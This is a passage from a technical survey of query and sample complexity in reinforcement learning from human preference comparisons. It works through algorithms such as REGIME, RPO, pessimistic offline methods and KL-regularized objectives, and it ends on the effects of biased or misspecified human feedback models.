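In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) study rewards that are linear in d features of the whole trajectory, so the best policy may depend on everything that has happened in the episode. The number of such policies is enormous, so in their proof they consider only those that are optimal for some choice of weights on the features. A manageable number of representative policies can approximate this smaller set.

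The method keeps every policy that could still be optimal. In each round, it runs the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that the data cover poorly, and a person compares the resulting trajectories. Many of these rounds are needed mainly to estimate what the actions do, but the person answers a question in those rounds too, so the number of comparisons grows with the size of the environment.

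REGIME, by Zhan and colleagues, separates exploration from questions:

1. The learner explores the environment without any rewards until it can predict the average features of every policy. It uses these predictions to choose N pairs of policies and runs each pair once.
2. People compare the two trajectories in each pair.
3. The learner fits the reward weights to the answers by maximum likelihood.
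4. It outputs the policy with the highest predicted reward.

To choose the pairs, REGIME keeps a design matrix Σ = λI + Σₙ xₙxₙᵀ, where xₙ is the difference in average features between the two policies in pair n and λ is a positive constant. The next pair is the one with the largest value of

‖x‖ = √( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x ).

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the first 99 pairs differed only in the first feature, by 1. Then Σ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair like these has a norm of 0.1, while a pair that differs only in the second feature, by 1, has a norm of 1. REGIME therefore chooses the pair that differs in the second feature.

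The proof multiplies two errors. Let x be the difference in average features between the best policy and the policy that REGIME outputs. Since the output is the best policy under the estimated weights, its true shortfall is at most the error in the weights applied to x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of

- the error in the weights, measured with Σ, which is about κ√d, and
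- ‖x‖, which is at most about √(d/N).

The bound on ‖x‖ holds because no pair of policies has a larger norm than the one REGIME would choose next. The squared norms of the N chosen pairs add up to at most about d·log N, by a standard result called the elliptical potential lemma. The largest available norm also never increases as Σ grows, so by the end it is no larger than the average. The shortfall is therefore about κd/√N, and setting this equal to ε gives

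N ≈ κ²d² / ε².

The full theorem also contains powers of H and the sizes of the features and weights, but nothing about the number of states.

Zhan and colleagues report that the method of Pacchiano and colleagues requires (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² comparisons. The following figures use S = 100, A = 10 and d = 20, and omit 1/ε², H and constants.

| Range of total reward | κ | Pacchiano et al. | REGIME | Ratio |
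|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2.0 million | 10,300 | 190 |
| 3 | 22 | 2.2 million | 196,000 | 11 |
| 5 | 150 | 11 million | 9.1 million | 1.2 |

For a reward range of 1, REGIME needs about 190 times fewer comparisons. At a range of 5 the advantage almost disappears, because the effect of lopsided answers dominates both formulas. The ratio also depends on which version of the older bound one uses. The abstract of *Dueling RL* gives a regret bound whose main dependence on S is S√(dT). This converts to S²d/ε² comparisons instead of S²Ad/ε², which reduces the ratio for a range of 1 from 190 to about 20.

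By the same calculation, REGIME still needs about two million episodes, so it reduces human effort but not exploration. A version for linear Markov decision processes needs about d⁶/ε² episodes, so the number of episodes no longer depends on S either.

Because the exploration doesn't depend on the reward, the learner can use the same trajectories to learn from different people. The coffee robot could show one set of trips to both of its owners. People can also answer all the questions in parallel. But early answers can't improve later questions. The design matrix favours pairs with very different features, which can make the comparisons lopsided. An algorithm that used earlier answers to choose its questions could move on to more evenly matched pairs.

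### Why these choices are hard to compute

Pacchiano et al. and Zhan et al. require the learner to find the pair of policies with the largest norm. Ordinary planning can work backwards through the episode because the best action in one state doesn't depend on what the policy would do in a state it didn't reach. When maximizing the norm, the best action can depend on what the policy would do in those other states, so the learner can't plan this way.

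Suppose a coin flip sends a robot to one of two rooms, where it turns left or right. The only feature is +1 for left and −1 for right. One policy in the pair turns at random, so its average feature is 0. If the other policy turns left in both rooms, it averages 1, and if it turns right in both, it averages −1. Either is as informative as possible. If it turns left in one room and right in the other, it averages 0, so the norm of the difference between the two policies' averages is zero. The best choice in the first room therefore depends on the choice in the second, even though the robot never visits both in one episode.

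With n rooms there are 2ⁿ combinations. With many features, the problem includes max-cut, the task of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Max-cut is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that the general problem is to maximise a convex function over all possible average visit counts. Efroni and colleagues had run into the same difficulty when learning from total scores. The method of Pacchiano and colleagues must also keep track of all the policies it has not yet ruled out, and Wu and Sun note that there can be exponentially many.

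### Planning for a random reward

In the rooms example, the learner could draw a random weight for the feature. The best policy turns left in every room if the weight is positive and right in every room if it is negative. Ordinary planning finds either policy, and both have the largest possible norm.

RPO (Randomized Preference Optimization), the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, uses this idea. In each round it fits the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood and draws random weights around a centre. Their spread is proportional to Σ⁻¹, so it is widest in the directions that past comparisons have covered least. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a nearly optimal policy for the random weights, and the person compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

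Not every draw leads to useful exploration, but the proof shows that at least about one in twelve is optimistic, meaning that the estimated improvement over the previous policy is at least as large under the random weights as under any weights in the confidence region. The other draws increase the number of comparisons by only a constant factor. But the draws have to extend about √d times as far as the confidence region, which increases the number of comparisons by a factor of d.

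RPO has two versions. If the centre of the draw is θ̂, the learner favours policies that already look good, and its regret is the √(κd³T) mentioned earlier. If the centre is zero, the learner ignores its estimate while choosing policies and only explores. At the end, it averages its T estimates of the weights and outputs a nearly optimal policy for the average. The shortfall of this policy is at most about √(κd³/T), so

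κd³ / ε²

comparisons are enough for an ε-optimal policy. The policies that this version runs along the way can be terrible.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare RPO's bound on comparisons with REGIME's bound on trajectories, which is (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε². REGIME's bound on comparisons is κ²d²/ε², so RPO's is smaller only if κ is larger than d. With d = 20 and a reward range of 1, the formulas give about 41,000 comparisons for RPO and 10,300 for REGIME. With a range of 5, they give 1.2 million and 9.1 million.

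RPO may also need far more episodes than comparisons. In every round, it plans for new weights to an accuracy of 1/√T. If each round explores from scratch and needs the usual worst-case number of episodes, SAH³ divided by the squared accuracy, the total is SAH³T² episodes, which grows like 1/ε⁴. A learner that first explored without rewards, as REGIME does, could reuse that data in every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms don't work this way.

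### Asking in batches

A person who has to answer one question after every round of training spends most of the time waiting. LRPO-OD, the second algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, collects many pairs of trajectories before the person compares any of them. It collects pairs until the determinant of the design matrix, computed as if the person had already compared them all, has grown by a factor of 1 + C. The determinant measures total information, because the volume of the confidence region is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant.

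The number of batches is at most about

( d / log(1 + C) ) · log( 1 + T/d )

if the features are scaled so that no trajectory's feature vector is longer than 1. With d = 20, C = 1 and T = 10,000, there are at most about 180 batches, with an average of at least 56 pairs in each. The regret bound is larger than RPO's by only a constant factor.

LRPO-OD also selects which pairs to show. It repeatedly picks the pair that would increase the determinant most, and may pick the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant is at least as large as it would be if the person had judged every pair once. For example, suppose there is one feature, so the design matrix is a single number, which starts at 1. A batch contains eight pairs that differ by 0.1 in that feature and one pair that differs by 1. One answer for each of the nine pairs would raise the number to 1 + 8 × 0.01 + 1 = 2.08. Two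 answers about the last pair raise it to 3, so LRPO-OD asks two questions instead of nine.

The theorem doesn't guarantee such savings. Sekhari and colleagues proved that any algorithm with regret of order √T needs on the order of T queries on some problem. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe LRPO-OD as the first online method that lets people answer in parallel. P2R's repeated votes on a trajectory can also be collected in parallel, but they all answer the same question.

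The experiments used Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A program with access to the true reward simulated the human answers. Training lasted 30 rounds with five comparisons per round, so RPO used at most 150 comparisons. All the versions performed about as well as PPO, a standard algorithm, did with the true reward. LRPO-OD performed best and used significantly fewer comparisons than the others.

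PPO used the true reward 4,915,200 times, about 33,000 times the number of answers RPO received. But RPO also used PPO for planning, with 30 updates in each of 30 rounds, or 900 in total. The figure for PPO alone corresponds to 50 updates, so if every update used the same amount of data, RPO needed 18 times as many simulator steps. That is worthwhile when simulation is fast, but a physical robot might take longer to run the extra steps than a person would take to answer more questions.

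### Rewards without a fixed list of features

All these bounds are useless if d is infinite. A kernel method replaces the list of features with a measure of similarity between state-action pairs, and assumes that rewards and transitions vary smoothly with that similarity. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends randomised exploration to this setting.

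In each round, the PROSTO algorithm estimates the reward from comparisons and adds a random smooth function to it, with larger values where the data give little information about the reward. It does this twice, plans a policy for each resulting reward function, and asks for one comparison between the two policies' trajectories. The computation time is polynomial in the number of rounds K.

The regret over K rounds is at most of order

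κ · H^(5/2) · K^(1−a), with a = (b − 1)² / ( 2b(b + 1) ),

when K is large, apart from logarithms. The number b measures smoothness and is always above 1. Regret that grows more slowly than K means that the average shortfall goes to zero, and Pavlovic and colleagues are the first to prove this for comparisons with the whole Matérn family, a widely used class of kernels.

Convergence can be extremely slow. The standard conversion from regret gives about (κH^(5/2)/ε)^(1/a) comparisons to reach a shortfall of ε. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, the exponent 1/a is about 3.4 if one number describes the state and action, and 12 if it takes five. With five numbers and ε = 0.1, that is a trillion comparisons multiplied by (κH^(5/2))^12. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible. The methods with the best known rates for rewards divide the space into small regions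 and treat each one separately, which doesn't work when a single answer covers a trajectory through many regions.

### The bounds side by side

The next table gives the number of comparisons needed for an ε-optimal policy, leaving out factors of H, constants and logarithms. The example uses S = 100, A = 10, d = 20 and a reward range of 1, and also leaves out the 1/ε² factor. The entry for Wu and Sun comes from converting their regret bound, with the threshold c set to about ε/√d. All the methods assume a known link function.

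| Method | Main assumptions | Comparisons | Example | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Finite S and A; reward linear in trajectory features | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | 2.0 million | No |
| P2R with UCBVI-BF | Finite S and A; people compare single steps | κ²d²/ε² | 10,300 | Yes |
| P2R with OMLE | Trajectory rewards and transitions from known classes | κ²d³/ε² | 207,000 | Not in general |
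| Wu and Sun | Rewards and transitions linear in the same features | κ²d⁵/ε² | 83 million | Yes |
| REGIME | Linear reward; exploration without rewards is feasible | κ²d²/ε² | 10,300 | No |
| RPO, exploring only | Linear reward; an algorithm that can plan for any weights | κd³/ε² | 41,000 | Yes, given that algorithm |
| PROSTO | Smooth rewards and transitions | (κ/ε)^(1/a) | – | Yes |

P2R with UCBVI-BF appears to combine REGIME's rate with efficient computation, but it needs people to judge single steps, and its κ comes from the range of rewards within one step. For whole trajectories, the rates of the efficient methods in the table have at least one more factor of d than REGIME's. The entry for Wu and Sun also makes their method look better than it usually would, because 20 features would rarely be enough to describe the transitions among 100 states.

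### Few queries as a share of all data

Large systems usually improve their policies by gradient steps, and Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that such a system could learn from human answers about less than 1% of its experience. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why so few answers can be enough. In each phase of its algorithm, PG-RLHF, people compare trajectories from the policies found so far with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy, and the learner fits a linear reward to their answers. The learner then keeps this reward fixed while making many gradient updates, with a bonus for state-action pairs that earlier policies rarely visited. Each update needs many simulated runs but no human answers. A second version replaces the linear reward with a two-layer neural network.

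Suppose there are ten phases, each with 1,000 comparisons and 100 updates, and each update uses 1,000 runs. People then make 10,000 comparisons while the learner makes a million runs for its updates, so the comparisons amount to about 1% of the runs. The share is small mainly because gradient updates use so much data. If each update needed ten times as many runs, the share would fall to 0.1%, but people would still have to make 10,000 comparisons.

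PG-RLHF also relies on an assumption about the baseline. The features of the baseline's trajectories must differ enough from those of any other policy, started from any state and action, in every direction that the baseline covers. Otherwise, some features cancel out in the comparisons. For example, the assumption fails if each state-action pair has its own feature, the baseline always opens with the same action, and no trajectory returns to the starting state. A policy that opens with the same action then produces no difference in the feature for that first state-action pair. A baseline that chooses its first action at random avoids this particular problem.

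## Comparisons collected in advance, and policies kept close to a reference

A learner that can request new comparisons can fill gaps in its data. Many teams can't do this because they have only a fixed set of comparisons collected earlier, often using other policies. How well they can do depends on which behaviours the set includes as well as how many comparisons it contains.

### A good fit and a bad policy

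Suppose a delivery robot can go through a corridor, a courtyard, or a meeting room, and taking a given route always produces the same trajectory. The courtyard is worth 0.2 more than the corridor, and the shortcut through the meeting room is worth 1 less than the corridor. The dataset contains 10,000 comparisons of the courtyard with the corridor and a single comparison of the meeting room with the corridor.

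The learner sets the corridor's reward to 0, allows the others to be anywhere between −2 and 2, and fits them by maximum likelihood. It estimates the courtyard's reward to within about 0.02. But its estimate for the meeting room depends on one noisy answer, which has a 27% chance of favoring the meeting room. If it does, the best-fitting reward is the maximum allowed, 2, and the robot drives through the meeting room on every trip, losing 1.2 each time compared with the courtyard. Averaged over both possible answers, the loss is 0.32 per trip. The fitted reward predicts nearly all of the data very well, but more comparisons of the other two routes would not reduce this loss.

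Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that such failures can persist at any sample size. In their four-action example, the best policy under the fitted reward falls short of the optimal policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. This can happen only because some comparison stays rare or absent however large the dataset is.

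Coverage is how well the dataset represents the behaviour of the policy the learner wants to find. In the example, the data cover the courtyard well and the meeting room badly.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner judges each policy by the worst reward function that is still plausible. The version of Zhu and colleagues assumes a reward that is linear in d known features, and has four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
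2. Collect all the weights that explain the answers nearly as well in a confidence set.
3. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward, relative to a reference, that any weights in the set allow.
4. Output the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

In the robot example, the lowest plausible reward is about 0.16 for the courtyard route and −2 for the meeting room route, because even a route worth −2 would win a single comparison 12% of the time. The robot therefore takes the courtyard route, whichever way the single comparison went.

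Step 3 needs the reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals the weight of the second feature but not the first, so the reward of either action alone remains completely uncertain. Subtracting the second action's features from both removes the first feature, whose weight is unknown.

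Pessimism works because the learner only needs to know the value of the best policy accurately. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy relative to the reference, and Ĵ(π) the lowest plausible one. If the true weights are in the confidence set, Ĵ is never above J, so the output π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*).

The second inequality holds because π̂ has the highest Ĵ. Only the uncertainty about π* remains, so routes that the data cover badly don't matter unless the best policy uses them.

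To measure this uncertainty, let x be the difference between the average features of the best policy and those of the reference, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the dataset, where z is the difference in features within a pair. The coverage coefficient is C = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), and the number of comparisons needed for an ε-optimal policy is of order

κ²·d·C² / ε²,

where κ is the curvature constant. With one feature each for the courtyard and the meeting room, C is about 1 if the courtyard is the best route and about 100 if the meeting room is. The second case needs 10,000 times as many comparisons because only one in 10,000 is informative. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order dC²/ε², so the dependence on d, C and ε is optimal for this class of problems.

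The simulations repeated the four-action problem 100 times at each of several dataset sizes between 10 and 500. As the dataset grew, the estimated weights became more accurate where the data were informative. The policy based on them did not improve, but the pessimistic policy did.

A pessimistic robot can also choose the wrong route. If the meeting room were worth 1 more than the corridor instead of 1 less, the robot would still take the courtyard and lose 0.8 on every trip. No analysis of the same dataset can reliably avoid both errors.

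Many language-model datasets contain rankings of K responses instead of pairwise comparisons. The learner can split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did in 2022, or fit the whole ranking at once. Both methods work with pessimism. Fitting the whole ranking is more accurate for large datasets. Its proven bound contains an extra factor of K⁴, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis.

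### Coverage of whole trajectories

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends pessimism to arbitrary classes of trajectory rewards. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, then outputs the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories.

Without features, the coverage coefficient has to compare errors directly. For a candidate reward r, let e(τ₀, τ₁) be its error in the difference in reward between two trajectories. The coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates, of

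( average e, with τ₀ from the target policy and τ₁ from the reference ) / √( average e² over the pairs in the dataset ).

This coefficient measures how much larger an error can be on the target policy than on the data. In the robot example, a candidate that assigns the meeting room a value of 2 instead of −1 has an error of 3 on that route but a root-mean-square error of only 0.03 on the data, so the coefficient is again 100.

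FREEHAND needs about C²κ²·log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons, where N measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, log N is about d, and the result matches Zhu and colleagues' up to logarithmic factors. If the reference is the distribution that produced one side of the pairs, the learned policy is also, with high probability, at least as good as the policy that generated that side. When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also takes the worst case over plausible environments. This adds a second error term, but the data only have to cover the transitions one step at a time.

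For the reward, covering single steps may not be enough. Suppose that an episode has two steps, and that every trajectory in the dataset goes either left twice or right twice, each half the time. The person rates the two as equal. There are at least two explanations:

| Trajectory | Reward under explanation 1 | Reward under explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 |
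| Left, right | 2 | 0 |
| Right, left | 0 | 2 |

Both explanations are sums of per-step rewards. The data contain every action at every step, but no learner can tell which mixed trajectory is best, and every learner loses at least 1 under one of the explanations. The problem would be easy if the learner could see the reward at each step. Zhan and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind and conclude that feedback on whole trajectories is intrinsically harder to learn from than per-step rewards.

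That conclusion depends on how the dataset was collected. Ren and Xie, whose 2026 result needs coverage only of single steps, draw both trajectories in each pair from one behaviour policy. If this policy chooses actions from the current state alone, it can't copy its first action at later steps, so it also produces the mixed trajectories in the table.

In the worst case, where each trajectory can have an arbitrary reward, the number of comparisons needed grows with the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. This ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If the reward class is restricted, the coefficient that takes the place of this ratio can be much smaller.

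If people compare single actions instead, Zhan and colleagues fit the advantages as in the single-action version of REGIME, without pessimism. The data must cover all the actions in the states that the optimal policy visits, and near-ties between actions must be rare. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to add pessimism here, because answers about the optimal policy's advantages don't directly bound the value of other policies.

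FREEHAND's search for the policy with the best worst case is hard to compute in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces the explicit confidence set with a game in which a model is optimized to give a pessimistic reward and the policy is optimized in response. The resulting algorithm, APPO, runs efficiently and still has a sample bound, provided the ratio between trajectory probabilities is bounded. It performed about as well as leading methods on simulated control tasks. Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, has a similar structure.

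### An old dataset and new questions

Many teams can afford a few new questions on top of an old dataset. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study this mixture for a rater who may not be very good. They describe the rater's competence with two numbers:

- b is how deliberate the rater is. If b = 0, every answer is a coin flip. As b grows, the rater almost always picks the trajectory they think is better.
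- λ is how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater judges by their own weights, which differ from the true ones by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ in each feature.

Low deliberateness only makes answers noisier, so more answers compensate for it, but more answers from the same rater can't make up for poor knowledge. Suppose two trajectories differ by 1 in a single feature with a true weight of 0.2. With λ = 50, the rater almost certainly has the sign of this weight right. With λ = 5, there is a 16% chance that the rater has it wrong, in which case asking the same person again would only make the learner more confident in the wrong choice.

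PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning) starts from a prior distribution over rewards and transitions and updates it with the old dataset. In each new episode, it draws two models from the current distribution, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies once, and asks the rater to compare the trajectories. At the end, it outputs the best policy for the most probable model. Where the old data already make the best choice clear, both draws lead to the same policy, so differences between the trajectories tend to come from what is still uncertain. Agnihotri (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, had used a similar warm start for single-step problems.

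The theorem bounds the simple regret, which is the expected shortfall of the final policy. After K new comparisons it is at most of order

√( δ₂·S²AH³ / K ), with δ₂ = 2e^(−N(1+γ)²) + e^(−N(1−γ)³/4).

N is the number of old comparisons, and γ bounds the rater's chance of error. With γ = 0.2, δ₂ falls from about 0.28 at N = 10 to about three in a million at N = 100. By this formula, 100 old comparisons make new ones almost unnecessary.

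This guarantee is too strong to be correct. The formula for δ₂ doesn't depend on the number of states, although 100 comparisons can't cover an environment with many thousands of states. It also allows the regret to fall at the same rate when the rater's answers are close to coin flips, even though learning from such answers takes about 1/b² times as many. The mistake is in a step of the proof that compares a sampled model with the true one, which bounds the error in the transitions but omits the error in the rewards. The printed formula for γ also has a sign error, which implies that a rater who knows less makes fewer mistakes. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many comparisons PSPL needs.

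The experiments are more convincing, though they use simulated raters. Exact posterior updates are impractical, so Agnihotri and colleagues refit the model with randomly dropped answers and a randomly shifted prior, and treat each fit as a draw from the posterior. They tested PSPL on two standard control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, with 1,000 old comparisons from a rater with b = 10 and λ = 50. Over five runs, PSPL had lower regret than two earlier algorithms, DPS and LPbRL, but LPbRL didn't receive the old data. Regret also fell as b, λ or N increased.

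A second experiment treated the 50 denoising steps of an image generator as a trajectory. It used 50,000 human comparisons as the old dataset, then 100,000 new episodes for each cluster of prompts. PSPL's images scored higher than those of DPS, and training took 3.73 hours, compared with 3.52 for DPS. The feedback on the new episodes came from an ideal simulated rater that used the same automatic scores as the final evaluation, so the experiment doesn't test how well PSPL works with a poor rater.

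In practice the learner also has to estimate the rater's competence. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest ways to estimate b from the data, but note that λ can hardly be estimated, because a dataset from one rater contains only one draw of the rater's weights.

### Choosing questions from the dataset

Another kind of dataset contains trajectories but no human comparisons. The learner can't run new episodes, but it can choose which recorded trajectories a person compares. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose the pairs that would help most in finding the best policy, rather than in estimating the reward everywhere.

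OPRIDE fits several reward functions to random resamples of the answers so far and learns a value function V for each. It then looks for two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, and two value functions V₁ and V₂, with the largest value of

| ( V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁) ) − ( V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂) ) |.

Suppose V₁ gives two trajectories the values 5 and 4, and V₂ gives them 3 and 2. The value functions disagree about each trajectory, but both favour the first by 1, so the formula gives 0 and the question would be useless. If V₁ instead gives the second trajectory 2 and V₂ gives it 4, V₁ favours the first trajectory by 3 and V₂ favours the second by 1. The formula then gives 4, and the answer would help rule out one of the value functions.

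After the questions are answered, OPRIDE adds pessimism in an unusual way, by giving less weight to future rewards where the value functions disagree most. This reduces the effect of overestimated rewards.

Yang and colleagues report strong results on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with as few as ten queries. Ten answers contain at most ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Most of the information must therefore come from the recorded trajectories and from how the learning algorithm generalises. A worst-case bound cannot rely on either.

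### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Language-model training usually handles poor coverage more simply, by penalising the new policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the new policy close to behaviour that people have judged. Zhu and colleagues see their theory as a justification for such penalties. The penalty also changes the objective, and therefore the number of comparisons a learner needs.

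For a one-step problem, the new objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(a) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) when π chooses the actions. The best policy has a closed form:

π*(a) = π₀(a)·e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(a) and substituting the result into J gives J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*), so the shortfall of any policy is

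J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Now suppose that the learner's reward estimates are off by e(a), and that it uses the closed form with these estimates. If the errors are small compared with β, the divergence is about half the variance of e/β, and

shortfall ≈ Var(e) / (2β).

With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference policy, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the estimation error. After n comparisons the error is about 1/√n, so the shortfall is about 1/(βn), and on the order of 1/(βε) comparisons are enough to reduce it to ε. A learner without the penalty picks the action with the highest estimate. If the error is about e and two actions are about e apart, it may pick the wrong one and lose about e. Its shortfall is therefore proportional to the error itself, so it needs about 1/ε² comparisons.

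### What the penalty costs

The policy that maximises the regularized objective differs from the policy with the highest reward. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's. The next table shows the regularized optimum for two reference policies.

| β | Picks A (reference: 50%) | Reward lost | Picks A (reference: 1%) | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.090 | 1.2% | 0.198 |
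| 0.1 | 88% | 0.024 | 6.9% | 0.186 |
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.00001 | 99.6% | 0.001 |

With β = 0.1 and a reference that rarely picks A, the "optimal" policy picks the worse response 93% of the time.

Suppose the reference is 50% and the learner estimates the difference in reward between A and B by comparing them directly n times. The figures below show how many comparisons are needed to reduce the average shortfall to ε when that difference is the least favourable.

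| ε | Regularized objective, β = 0.1 | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 120,000 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 12 million |

The first column measures the shortfall from the regularized optimum, and the second measures the shortfall from the highest reward. After 5,000 comparisons, the first learner is within 0.001 of the regularized optimum, but that optimum can lose up to 0.028 in reward. A learner that picked the winner of the 5,000 comparisons would lose at most about 0.005 on average. To keep the regularized optimum within ε of the highest reward for every possible difference, β can be at most about 3.6ε. With β at 3.6ε, the formula behind the first column, 1/(2βε), gives about 0.14/ε², close to the 0.12/ε² behind the second.

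The fast rate therefore helps someone who wants the regularized policy itself, for example because they don't trust the reward far from the reference. It doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed to find the policy that people like best.

### Doing without pessimism

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (October 2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues proved that a fixed dataset of comparisons is enough for the 1/ε rate even without pessimism. Their greedy learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and outputs the policy that maximizes the regularized objective under that fitted reward. Zhao and colleagues had reached the same rate earlier that year with a pessimistic method.

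This would fail in the example with the meeting room if the robot had no penalty. With one, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the closed form implies that

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(a)/π₀(a) ≤ e^(1/β)

for the best policy under any candidate reward. An overestimated action can gain only a limited amount of probability, so the data need to cover only the reference policy, which the learner knows in advance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a sufficient number of comparisons is

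(6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·C·log(N/δ) / ε.

N is the number of candidate reward functions. C is the largest ratio between a response pair's probability under the reference policy and its probability in the data. C equals 1 if both responses in the data are drawn from the reference policy.

The exponential factor is a serious limitation. The constant in front of C is about 120 for β = 1 but about 80 billion for β = 0.1. For β = 0.1, a 1/ε² bound with moderate constants is smaller at any accuracy that matters in practice. The two-response calculation needed only 1/(2βε) comparisons, so the exponential factor isn't necessary in every problem. It comes from using the probability ratio above to transfer errors from the reference policy to the worst candidate.

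Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that don't follow any reward function. The target is then the equilibrium of a regularized game between two policies, which is related to the von Neumann winner. The bound on the number of comparisons still grows like 1/ε, but it contains e^(8/β). When the learner can request new comparisons, it compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference, and its regret over T rounds grows like log T instead of √T. In simulations with six actions and β = 1, the greedy method had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

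All these results are for problems with a single step. They also measure regret and accuracy against the regularized optimum.

### Where the fast rate begins

For problems with many steps, the sharpest result so far concerns a learner that already knows the rewards. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the learner can sample the next state for any state and action it likes. With K state-action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

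K·H³ / ( ε·max{ε, β} ),

provided ε is not too large. If ε is above β, this is the familiar KH³/ε². The fast rate begins at about ε = β, because only then are the errors in the estimated values small compared with β, as the quadratic approximation requires. For K = 1,000, H = 10 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 100 million samples at ε = 0.1, with or without the penalty. At ε = 0.001, it gives 10 billion with the penalty and a trillion without it.

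Earlier bounds of order 1/ε had H⁵ in place of H³. Liu removes the extra factor by tracking how errors at successive states depend on each other, instead of adding up the worst case at every step. The remaining H³ comes from states that a trajectory visits repeatedly, since an error there counts at every visit. In a small test problem with loops, the error constant grew like H^3.02. It grew like H^2.06 when Liu replaced the loops with chains of new states, so that no state occurred twice.

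With a uniform reference policy, the regularized optimum is within βH·log A of the highest possible value, where A is the number of actions. To guarantee an accuracy of ε in reward alone, this bound requires β of about ε/(H·log A), which is below ε and therefore in the slow regime. The trade-off in the two-response example also appears in longer problems. If β is large enough, the reference policy is itself ε-optimal for the regularized objective, and the learner needs no data.

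These bounds count samples of the environment, not answers from people. For comparisons of whole trajectories, neither Liu nor Wu and colleagues establish where the fast rate begins or how it depends on the horizon.

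## When the assumed model of human feedback is wrong

Most of the theorems so far assume that people's answers follow a known formula and that errors are random and independent from one answer to the next. Real answers also contain errors that recur whenever the same question comes up. Asking more questions averages out the random errors but not the recurring ones.

For the coffee robot's first owner, a clean run is worth 1.0 and a careful walk 0.8, so under the Bradley–Terry model the owner prefers the run 55% of the time. Suppose the owner finds a running robot alarming to watch, which lowers the run's apparent reward by 0.28, even though they are glad of the speed once the coffee arrives. They now prefer the run only 48% of the time. If the learner goes with the majority, this is how often it wrongly chooses the walk:

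| Answers | Noise only | Noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 16% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 0.08% | 90% |
| 10,001 | almost never | 99.997% |

With a bias of 0.1 instead of 0.28, the run would still win 52.5% of the time. The learner would find the right answer, but by Hoeffding's inequality it would need 2,400 comparisons instead of the 600 needed without bias. A bias smaller than the value gap requires more comparisons, while a larger one leads the learner to choose the wrong answer with high confidence. Checking how well a Bradley–Terry model fits can't reveal the bias, because the answers with a bias of 0.28 fit such a model perfectly, with rewards of 0.72 and 0.8.

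### The wrong link function

A wrong link function does no harm if the learner only has to choose between two fixed trajectories and the better trajectory wins more than half the time. It becomes a problem when the learner converts win rates into rewards and averages them.

Suppose a person follows the Bradley–Terry model but answers one question in ten by tossing a coin. A learner that doesn't know about the coin badly underestimates large differences:

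| True difference in reward | Better option wins | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

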